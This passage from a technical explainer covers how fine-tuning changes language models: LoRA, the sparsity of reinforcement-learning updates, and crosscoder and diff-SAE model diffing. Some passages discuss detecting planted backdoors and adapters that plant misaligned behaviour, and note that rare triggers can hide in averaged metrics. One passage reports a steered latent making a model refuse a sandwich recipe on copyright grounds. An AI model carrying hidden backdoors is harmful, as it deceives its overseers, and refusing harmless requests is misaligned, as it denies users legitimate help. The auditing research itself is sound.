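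The 90% standard is lenient. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, the target is 90% of that, or 81%. Guessing gets 50%, so a model that reaches the target has gained only 31 of the 40 points that ordinary fine-tuning adds over guessing.

Aghajanyan and colleagues call the measure a continuous relaxation of the sparsification problem. If $P$ could only pick out $d$ individual weights, $z$ would be a sparse change to the model. Their $P$ mixes all the weights together, so a change with 207 trained entries in the basis that $P$ defines alters practically all 355 million weights.

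### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took these results as a reason to think that the change in each weight matrix could have a low rank. (The results support this only loosely, since a change in a few random directions usually has full rank.) LoRA freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$
W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA
$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank $r$ is 16, then $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 entries, under 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behavior doesn't change until training begins.

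For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, training with LoRA at rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Although the file is small, LoRA usually changes every weight in every matrix it adapts, because each entry of $BA$ is a sum of 16 products and is zero only by coincidence. If developers add $BA$ to $W_0$ before they release the model, anyone who compares it with the original weight by weight will find differences nearly everywhere, except where rounding removes them. They could still discover the low rank by analysing the difference between the matrices, much as researchers can detect ROME's rank-one edits.

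### Does LoRA make the same change as full fine-tuning?

On many tasks, LoRA performs as well as training all the weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, searching for the best learning rate for each. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the dataset was too large for its number of parameters. It also did worse when applied only to the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done.

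In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in this setting even at rank 1. Thinking Machines had expected this because a reward of "right" or "wrong" provides at most one bit of information per answer. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters.

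Equal scores don't imply equal changes, however. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weight matrices themselves using the singular value decomposition. This writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a strength (its singular value) and a direction (its singular vector). They defined an intruder dimension as a singular vector $y_j$ of the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the original singular vectors $x_i$:

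$$
\max_i \cos(y_j,x_i)<\epsilon
$$

A new vector can meet this condition even though the original vectors span the whole space. If it points equally along 4,096 perpendicular directions, it has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions, which are directions unlike any in the pretrained weight matrix, among the ten strongest singular vectors at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 on a mathematics dataset. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to directions the matrix already had.

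Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened the intruder dimensions after training. The models recovered much of their ability to predict text like their pre-training data and became only slightly worse at the new task, so intruder dimensions cause some forgetting. LoRA still tended to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, though not always. LoRA settings that gave nearly the same accuracy on the new task could cause very different amounts of forgetting.

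An intruder dimension is new and strong, so it should be easier to find than a slight adjustment to many existing directions. A method for finding changes in a model may therefore work on LoRA models, including those with the very low-rank adapters that researchers use to plant misaligned behaviour, but do worse on fully fine-tuned ones.

### Thirteen numbers

Adapters can be far smaller than a rank-1 LoRA. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used the update

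$$
W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}
$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the strongest singular directions of $W$, the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Many weight matrices can share the same $v_i$. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on primary-school word problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The explanation that Morris and colleagues offer is that supervised fine-tuning has to absorb every detail of the example answers, relevant or not.

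The gain of 15 points probably overstates how much the model learned. In a second experiment with a different set-up, the model scored 88.2% on the same kind of problem before training and 91.8% after. Morris and colleagues also mention that the pre-training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder, training the 13 numbers added 9.8 points. That is about two thirds of the 14.9 points added by full fine-tuning, which is still remarkable for 26 bytes.

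*Tina* used reinforcement learning to train a small LoRA adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the result was competitive with the best reasoning models built on the same base. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, 2026) also trained small adapters, on models of at most that size, for under 24 hours on a single GPU. It found that success depended critically on the adapter's capacity and on the starting model.

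So 13 trained numbers may be enough to describe a useful change, but that change affects far more than 13 weights. The formula implies that each trained number alters practically every weight in every matrix that uses it, which means billions of weights if the method adapts the whole model.

### Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights alone

LoRA constrains the change, so it can't show what unconstrained training would do. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after full fine-tuning. They measured

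$$
\text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert_0}{n}
$$

which is the share of the $n$ weights that stayed the same. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001.

Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Reinforcement learning here includes methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The training did not explicitly encourage sparsity. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

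The changes were spread throughout the model, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly every matrix of every layer. They were sparse but had nearly full rank, averaging above 99% of the maximum in the four models tested. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is likewise sparse and has full rank. LoRA, by contrast, makes low-rank, dense changes.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training with every weight frozen except the ones that had changed the first time. For two training methods, the new models scored at least as well as those from the first run, and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights were the same as in the first run. With a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched. This complete match would mean little if training rarely moves a weight by more than 0.0001, because the model before fine-tuning would then match almost as well.

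The main proposed explanation for why reinforcement learning changes few weights is that it trains on text the model is already likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only 7% to 8% unchanged. Some of these models were public releases, so they may have differed in other ways, such as the learning rate.

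### A better test for changed weights

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that has 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values is larger for larger weights. For a weight of 0.001, the next value is 0.0000076 away, and Mukherjee and colleagues would have counted a move that small as no change.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a relative test instead. They counted a weight as unchanged if

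$$
|\hat w-w|\le 0.001\,\max(|w|,|\hat w|)
$$

which for bfloat16 numbers is the same as requiring them to be identical. By this test, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning between 0.6% and 18.8%. The contrast survives, but many of the individual figures are lower. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, who kept the fixed tolerance, analysed some of the same models:

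| Model | Training | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, relative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 2.8% | 2.8% |

### Steps too small to store

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value after the step. The updates are usually too small to change the stored value, because bfloat16 rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size.

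A weight of 0.01 changes in bfloat16 only if a step exceeds a threshold of about 0.000039. Adam, the standard training algorithm, moves each weight by about the learning rate at each step, however large the gradient is. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, so the step is about 13 times too small to change the stored value. The same step can change a weight of 0.0005, which has a threshold of about 0.000002. But in the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, about 95% to 98% of the weights were too large for a typical step to change their bfloat16 values.

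If the weights are stored only in bfloat16, the weight of 0.01 doesn't change even after a thousand such steps. Developers usually also keep a 32-bit copy, where small steps add up. After about 13 steps in the same direction, the bfloat16 value moves to the next one. As a result, far more weights have changed by the end of training than change in any one step.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared number formats within a single training run of a 30-billion-parameter model:

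| Number format | Weights that changed in an average step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit with finer spacing (FP16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

The same update therefore looks dense or extremely sparse depending on how precisely we write it down.

The most direct evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which removed the rounding by repeating its reinforcement learning entirely in 32-bit precision. The resulting models performed just as well, but their weight changes were no longer sparse. This also casts doubt on what the frozen-weights experiment showed, because freezing the other weights should make little difference if they would hardly have moved in bfloat16 anyway.

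Zhu and colleagues agree that the sparsity is superficial, since it largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-bit values used in training let small steps accumulate. One of their models still had 38% of its weights unchanged after more than 3,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.000003, 3,000 steps in one direction would move a weight by 0.009, or 230 times the threshold for a weight of 0.01. If each step went up or down at random, the typical net change would be 0.00016, only about four times the threshold. So the weights that look unchanged may have received many steps that mostly cancelled out.

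According to Zhu and colleagues, the structure of the original model also influences which weights change. Reinforcement learning keeps each step close to the model's current behaviour, the steps avoid the strongest singular directions of the weight matrices, and rounding then hides the smallest changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix (part of attention), 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance.

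Rounding could explain part of this overlap too. Changes to small weights are more likely to survive rounding, and the same weights were small at the start of every run. The overlap also disappeared when Zhu and colleagues rotated the model's internal coordinates without changing its outputs, so it depends on the basis.

The number format therefore creates much of the sparsity. The sparsity is still a real property of the released model, since a weight with the same stored value has the same effect as before. It is useful for sending updates between computers, as Miahi and Belilovsky intended, but it is poor evidence that reinforcement learning needs to change only a few weights.

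### Pruning and merging

Another way to find out how much of a change matters is to delete some of it, or to combine it with another change. Both start from the task vector, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones:

$$
\delta=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_0
$$

Wu and colleagues describe two popular methods that make task vectors sparser before adding several of them to one model. DARE deletes entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. TIES also prunes the vectors, then resolves conflicts where they would change the same weight in opposite directions.

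Random pruning does the least damage to dense changes, so a change that survives it was not necessarily sparse. Suppose fine-tuning raises 1,000 of a neuron's input weights by 0.001 each, and every input is 1, so the neuron's total input rises by 1. If we delete 90% of these changes at random and multiply the rest by 10, the total still rises by about 1, give or take 0.1. If fine-tuning had instead raised a single weight by 1, the same pruning would delete the whole change nine times out of ten, and otherwise make it ten times too large.

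Wu and colleagues merged two 7-billion-parameter models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and every standard method they tried produced a model more accurate than the average of the pair. Every method did worse than the average when they merged two models trained with reinforcement learning. They call this the "sparsity curse", because the sparse changes made by reinforcement learning ought to be easier to combine if they rarely affect the same weights.

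The changes from separate reinforcement learning runs were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer, so simple averaging weakens them. The average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which contains only half of each change, whereas averaging two identical changes would preserve them in full. This doesn't explain why the other methods also failed. Wu and colleagues suggest that each run learns its own fragile shortcut to better answers. Their method, which protects the weights that matter most to each task, worked much better than the standard ones.

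The finding that different runs change many of the same weights is compatible with their changes being perpendicular, because a count of changed weights doesn't include the direction in which each one moved. For example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) affect the same two weights and are perpendicular. One could therefore learn little about what a particular run had taught the model from a list of the weights that reinforcement learning tends to alter.

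### Changed weights and changed behaviour

As with neurons, a small share of the weights can still be far too many to inspect. DPO left 95.2% of the weights unchanged in a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, but the other 4.8% is about 3.4 billion weights.

The number of weights changed is also a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. The rotation that Zhu and colleagues used alters the weights but not the outputs. A change to only a few weights isn't necessarily harmless either, since a few large changes may affect behaviour more than millions of tiny ones.

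Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a better predictor of forgetting. They trained a small network to recognize both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. The more its outputs on the digits changed, the worse it became at recognizing clothing. They measured the change in outputs with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ give to each answer:

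$$
\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}
$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. If the original model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with only 34% for the L1 size of the weight change and 52% for the L1 size of the change in activations. In language models, the divergence was a weaker but still good predictor, accounting for 71% of the variation.

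This also suggests why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches the same score with a smaller change in outputs, because it trains on answers the model already gives. In the digit task, they could calculate which correct labels would change the outputs least, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues had instead thought that reinforcement learning might cause less forgetting because it changes fewer weights.

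However, the average divergence can hide a change in rare behaviour, as the average loss can in the pruning tests on neurons. A backdoor that triggers on one prompt in a million would add only 0.00002 to the average, even if the divergence on that prompt were 20.

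## Comparing two models with one sparse dictionary

Researchers can run two models on the same text and compare their activations instead of counting changed weights. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder, which can make this comparison, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They wanted to review a new model the way programmers review software, by checking what changed since the last version. They state the sparsity assumption openly, citing earlier results that offered hope that fine-tuning makes "a small set of changes" to a mostly unchanged model.

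### How a crosscoder works

At a given layer and token, the base model has an activation $x^{\text{base}}$ and the chat model fine-tuned from it has an activation $x^{\text{chat}}$. A crosscoder reads both and computes a single code:

$$
c_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot x^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot x^{\text{chat}}+b_j\big)
$$

It then rebuilds each activation from this code, with a separate decoder vector for each model (and a constant offset, left out here):

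$$
\hat x^{\text{base}}=\sum_j c_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat x^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j c_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}
$$

Training minimizes

$$
\lVert x^{\text{base}}-\hat x^{\text{base}}\rVert_2^2+\lVert x^{\text{chat}}-\hat x^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j c_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert_2+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2\big)
$$

If the base model doesn't use a concept, a base decoder vector for it would increase both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks that vector to zero. We can therefore look for concepts that only one model has by comparing the lengths of the two decoder vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the measure

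$$
\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert_2}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert_2\big)}\right)
$$

They label a latent "chat-only" if this value is at least 0.9, "base-only" if it is at most 0.1, and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent's base decoder vector is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector. Latents outside these ranges get no label.

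Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear clusters, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. By this count, less than 1% of the latents are exclusive to one model or the other.

Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They also found a few thousand shared latents whose decoder vectors for the two models had little or even negative correlation. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways, a kind of change that a count of exclusive latents leaves out.

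### Competition for space in the dictionary

In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, investigated why exclusive latents are so hard to read. In their crosscoders, these latents were active on about ten times as many tokens as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. (Researchers call such latents dense, meaning that they are often active, not that they have many non-zero entries.)

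To find the cause, they built artificial activations for two models from features they had chosen. In one test, with 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model, and 4,096 latents, the exclusive latents were no more active than the shared ones. In another, with 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model, and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents became much more active. The problem appeared even though the dictionary still had more latents than there were true features.

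Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this as competition for latents. A shared latent adds to the penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 1 and adds 0.4 to the penalty in each model that uses it. A shared latent then improves the loss by 1.2 and an exclusive one by 0.6. If there are too few latents for every feature, an exclusive latent must be useful on about twice as many inputs to compete with a shared one, and one way to do that is to combine several unrelated concepts. They argue that there are always too few latents for real models, because no dictionary has come close to covering everything a large model represents.

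Their remedy is to designate some latents as shared, giving each one decoder vector for both models and 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty, so that these latents can capture much of what the models have in common. With 10,000 designated latents out of about 250,000, the latents exclusive to one model became less active and easier to interpret. When a base model was compared with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most of the exclusive latents related to using tools or acting as a chatbot. The method also worked on a model with a planted backdoor.

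Each model had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones covered similar subjects. If fine-tuning mainly added concepts, we would expect the chat model to have more. The artificial models didn't reproduce this symmetry until Mishra-Sharma and colleagues changed the set-up so that both models had the same features but sometimes used them on different inputs. The crosscoder then represented one feature as two exclusive latents, one for each model. Some concepts that seem exclusive to one real model may therefore exist in both.

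### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has it too. They call one complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and its latent has an activation of 1. If no other latent overlaps with it, the penalty shortens each decoder vector from the true strength by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if the strength is less than $\lambda/2$, just as it shrinks the values in an SAE's code. With $\lambda=0.3$, the chat decoder vector has length 0.85 and the base one has length 0. It then looks as if chat training created the concept, although the training only strengthened an existing concept tenfold. The base model's 0.1 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

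This latent would count as chat-only even without shrinkage, because its true strengths give $\Delta=0.95$. But shrinkage can change the label. If the base strength were 0.3, the true $\Delta$ would be 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range. Shrinkage would reduce the lengths to 0.85 and 0.15, which would raise $\Delta$ to 0.91, and the latent would be labeled chat-only.

The error comes from adding the two lengths separately. An ordinary SAE trained on both activations joined end to end would penalize the length of the combined vector, $\sqrt{\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}$. This penalty would shrink both parts by about 15%, to 0.85 and 0.085, preserving their ratio. Lindsey and colleagues considered this version but preferred separate lengths for finding features specific to one model, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the combined version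 doesn't produce exclusive features. The three clusters therefore depend on the penalty, and Minder and colleagues conclude that they are an artifact of the loss rather than a meaningful distinction between concepts.

### Latent decoupling

The other error is latent decoupling, in which two exclusive latents replace a shared one. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same strength on the same inputs. One shared latent with an activation of 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of $1\times(1+1)=2$, in units of $\lambda$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with an activation of 1, together have a penalty of $1\times(0+1)+1\times(1+0)=2$. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the L1 loss does not favor the shared latent.

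The same thing can happen if the models use the concept on slightly different inputs. Suppose it is active in both models on 80 texts, only in the chat model on 10 others and only in the base model on another 10. The most informative description has three latents, one for each case. But two exclusive latents, each active on 90 texts, give the same reconstruction:

| | Three latents | Two exclusive latents |
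|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, summed over the texts | 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180 | 90 + 90 = 180 |
| Active latents, summed over the texts | 80 + 10 + 10 = 100 | 90 + 90 = 180 |
| Places in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |

If places in the dictionary are scarce, the L1 crosscoder has a reason to choose the misleading description.

Minder and colleagues therefore tried a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the activations with the $nk$ largest values of $c_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero, so each token has $k$ active latents on average. The rule doesn't penalize decoder length, so a base decoder vector of length 0.1 can stay at that length. A concept that both models use at the same time takes up one active slot if they share a latent and two if each model has its own, so the rule favours the shared latent.

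BatchTopK has its own bias, however, which favors shared latents and so hides some real differences between the models. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. They got more chat-only latents but no more genuine ones, because the change increased decoupling, which creates false differences.

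### Checking the latents in Gemma

To find out how common these errors are, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's chat decoder vector and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$
\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert \beta\,c_j(i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-x^{\text{base}}(i)\big\rVert_2^2
$$

where $i$ runs over tokens. The same calculation for the chat model gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ measures how far the concept is present in both. Suppose a latent is active with a value of 1 on 100 tokens. If the chat model has the concept at strength 2 on all of them, and the base model has it at strength 2 on half of them, the multiples are 2 and 1 and the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio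 near 1 means that both models have it equally.

Two variants of the ratio distinguish complete shrinkage from decoupling. If complete shrinkage has occurred, the concept should appear in the reconstruction error, the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. If decoupling has occurred, the concept should appear in the reconstruction, because other latents have supplied it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

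Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with about 100 latents active per token in each. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. Many were as visible in the base model's reconstruction as shared latents were, and the error ratios reached about 0.5. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. Its 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ included more chat-specific ones than the L1 set did, whatever threshold they used. They saw the same contrast in two Llama 3 models, and similar effects in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

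The thresholds are still a matter of judgement. A latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.4 counts as "chat-specific", even though the base model's reconstruction contains the concept at 40% of its strength in the chat model's.

Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs of L1 latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). Decoupling predicts such pairs, but about 60% of them were mostly active in different contexts, and some almost never overlapped. The models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them on different occasions, which is a real effect of training even though no new concept appeared. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now appears in new places.

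The genuine latents are easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". Several relate to refusals but have different triggers. One responds to requests for bomb-making instructions, and another responds to hostile remarks about a nationality but not to the bomb request. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the worst shrinkage and decoupling were the hardest to interpret, which may explain why some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were puzzling.

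### How much of the difference the latents capture

Even readable latents could account for only a small part of what chat training changed. Minder and colleagues tested this with patching, which replaces activations in one model with activations from elsewhere. They ran the base model up to layer 13, added the contributions of chosen latents from the chat decoder, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to compare the resulting predictions with those of the normal chat model. The baseline for judging the latents is the divergence with nothing added.

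For 512 chat conversations, using all the latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens. The gap was more than three times as large over those early tokens as over full responses, so the crosscoder did best where the models differed most. The start of a response often determines whether the model will answer, refuse or simply continue the user's text.

Minder and colleagues then did the reverse, keeping the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model and adding the error from the chat model, which is everything in the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents had, but on the first nine tokens its result was more than twice as bad as that of the latents. The two results over full responses add up to more than 100% because the gap isn't a sum of separate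 parts. For example, either of two changes might be enough to prevent the same mistake.

This is the clearest evidence that a crosscoder's latents do not capture everything that affects the model's behaviour. The error has no sparse description in the crosscoder's dictionary, yet it contains at least as much information as the latents about how the chat model continues a response.

The exclusive latents account for only part of the difference between the models. When Minder and colleagues ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents by $\Delta$, the top half closed 50% of the gap in the first nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. That top half contains nearly 1,600 latents, which is a lot for a person to check. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half by $\Delta$ did no better than the bottom half, but ranking by Latent Scaling worked almost as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

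The two crosscoders closed almost exactly the same share of the gap when all their latents were used. They contained similar information about the difference between the models but produced very different lists of what was new in the chat model. Good overall performance is therefore no evidence that a crosscoder has assigned its latents to the right model.

### Template tokens

Chat models process conversations in which special template tokens mark where the user's message ends and the model's response begins. About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on these tokens. Minder and colleagues tested the tokens' importance by using the chat model's full activation at every template token and the base model's activation everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens. This worked as well as, or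 slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the latents at every token.

A few positions can have such a large effect because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the chat model stores a summary of the request, including whether to refuse, at the marker that opens its response, every later token can use it. This is sparsity in position, but it doesn't imply sparsity in latents, because the test copied the whole activation at each template token.

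The result may also overstate what chat training added. A base model has probably seen few examples of the chat format, so its activations at those tokens may be poor for reasons unrelated to chat behaviour. Replacing those activations would then help partly by compensating for the unfamiliar format. A base model trained a little on the format, but not on how to answer, would be a better comparison.

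### Training on the difference itself

A crosscoder uses most of its latents to represent what the two models have in common. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) avoided this with a simpler method. They subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's at each token and trained an ordinary SAE on the differences.

This "diff-SAE" closed 88% of the gap in the patching test, and its error closed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were about 60%. When Dumas and colleagues used only latents with low Latent Scaling ratios, the diff-SAE closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and an SAE trained on the chat model alone closed 10% to 20%.

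The diff-SAE had more latents that met this condition, so the researchers also trained a version with only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activation. With about 100 latents active per token, it still closed 82% of the gap. This suggests that most of the behavioural effect of chat training has a fairly sparse description on any one token. The effect may not have a sparse description across all tokens, since the test used every latent in the dictionary and there were as many latents as dimensions.

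The comparison also shows how much the basis matters, since much of the crosscoder's error had a sparse description in a dictionary built for the difference between the models. But the difference alone doesn't show whether the base model already had a concept. If chat training raises a concept's strength from 1 to 2, the difference is the same as if it had created the concept at strength 1.

### Comparing unrelated models

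Developers often release models with new architectures, which may have no base model to subtract. The two models' residual streams may have different numbers of dimensions, and even if the numbers match, the coordinates don't correspond. A crosscoder can still compare such models because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, designed a version for this purpose, the dedicated-feature crosscoder. It divides the latents in advance into a set $A$ for one model, a set $B$ for the other and a shared set $S$. Training minimizes

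$$
\Big\lVert x^A-\sum_{j\in A\cup S}c_j\,d_j^A\Big\rVert_2^2+\Big\lVert x^B-\sum_{j\in B\cup S}c_j\,d_j^B\Big\rVert_2^2
$$

with BatchTopK to keep the code sparse and an extra term to revive unused latents. A latent in $A$ can't contribute to model B at all, so it gains nothing by representing something the models share. In an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, by contrast, even the most exclusive latents were only partly exclusive. Among the 500 latents most biased towards Llama, the Llama decoder vector accounted for 89% of the two vectors' combined length on average.

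Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which about 51 were exclusive to each model. The design found more of the exclusive concepts than two earlier designs, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually produced more false positives. They argue that this is the right trade-off for a safety audit, since an auditor can test a false positive but not a feature the design missed. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones.

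They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. To test whether a latent was exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They translated the latent's direction with this map, steered each model by adding its version of the direction to its activations, and asked a language model how similar the effects were. More latents from the dedicated sets than from an ordinary crosscoder were highly exclusive by this test. One Qwen latent controlled whether the model repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one Llama latent made the model assert American superiority. Steering with either latent had almost no effect on the other model.

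In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, Jiralerspong and Bricken unexpectedly found a GPT-OSS latent for refusing requests on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing but mostly made up the requested text instead of reproducing it.

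The search found these differences without a list of behaviours to check. But most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen. The results also varied with the random seed. The broad latent for the Party's positions appeared in all three otherwise identical training runs, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two.

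A dedicated-feature crosscoder also cannot measure how sparse the difference between two models is, because the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents before training. Jiralerspong and Bricken set aside 5% of the dictionary in their main experiments. With 1% or 3%, they still found the two main political latents but missed some narrower ones, such as one about Taiwan. A difference in representation, which an exclusive latent indicates, does not necessarily mean a difference in knowledge. Llama may know the Party's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to the one in Qwen.

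Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, had more trouble with two small models that they had trained separately, one of them a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary crosscoder labelled many latents as shared although each latent's two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share, but the angle alone doesn't show that. Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so we would expect the same concept to point in different directions in the two models.

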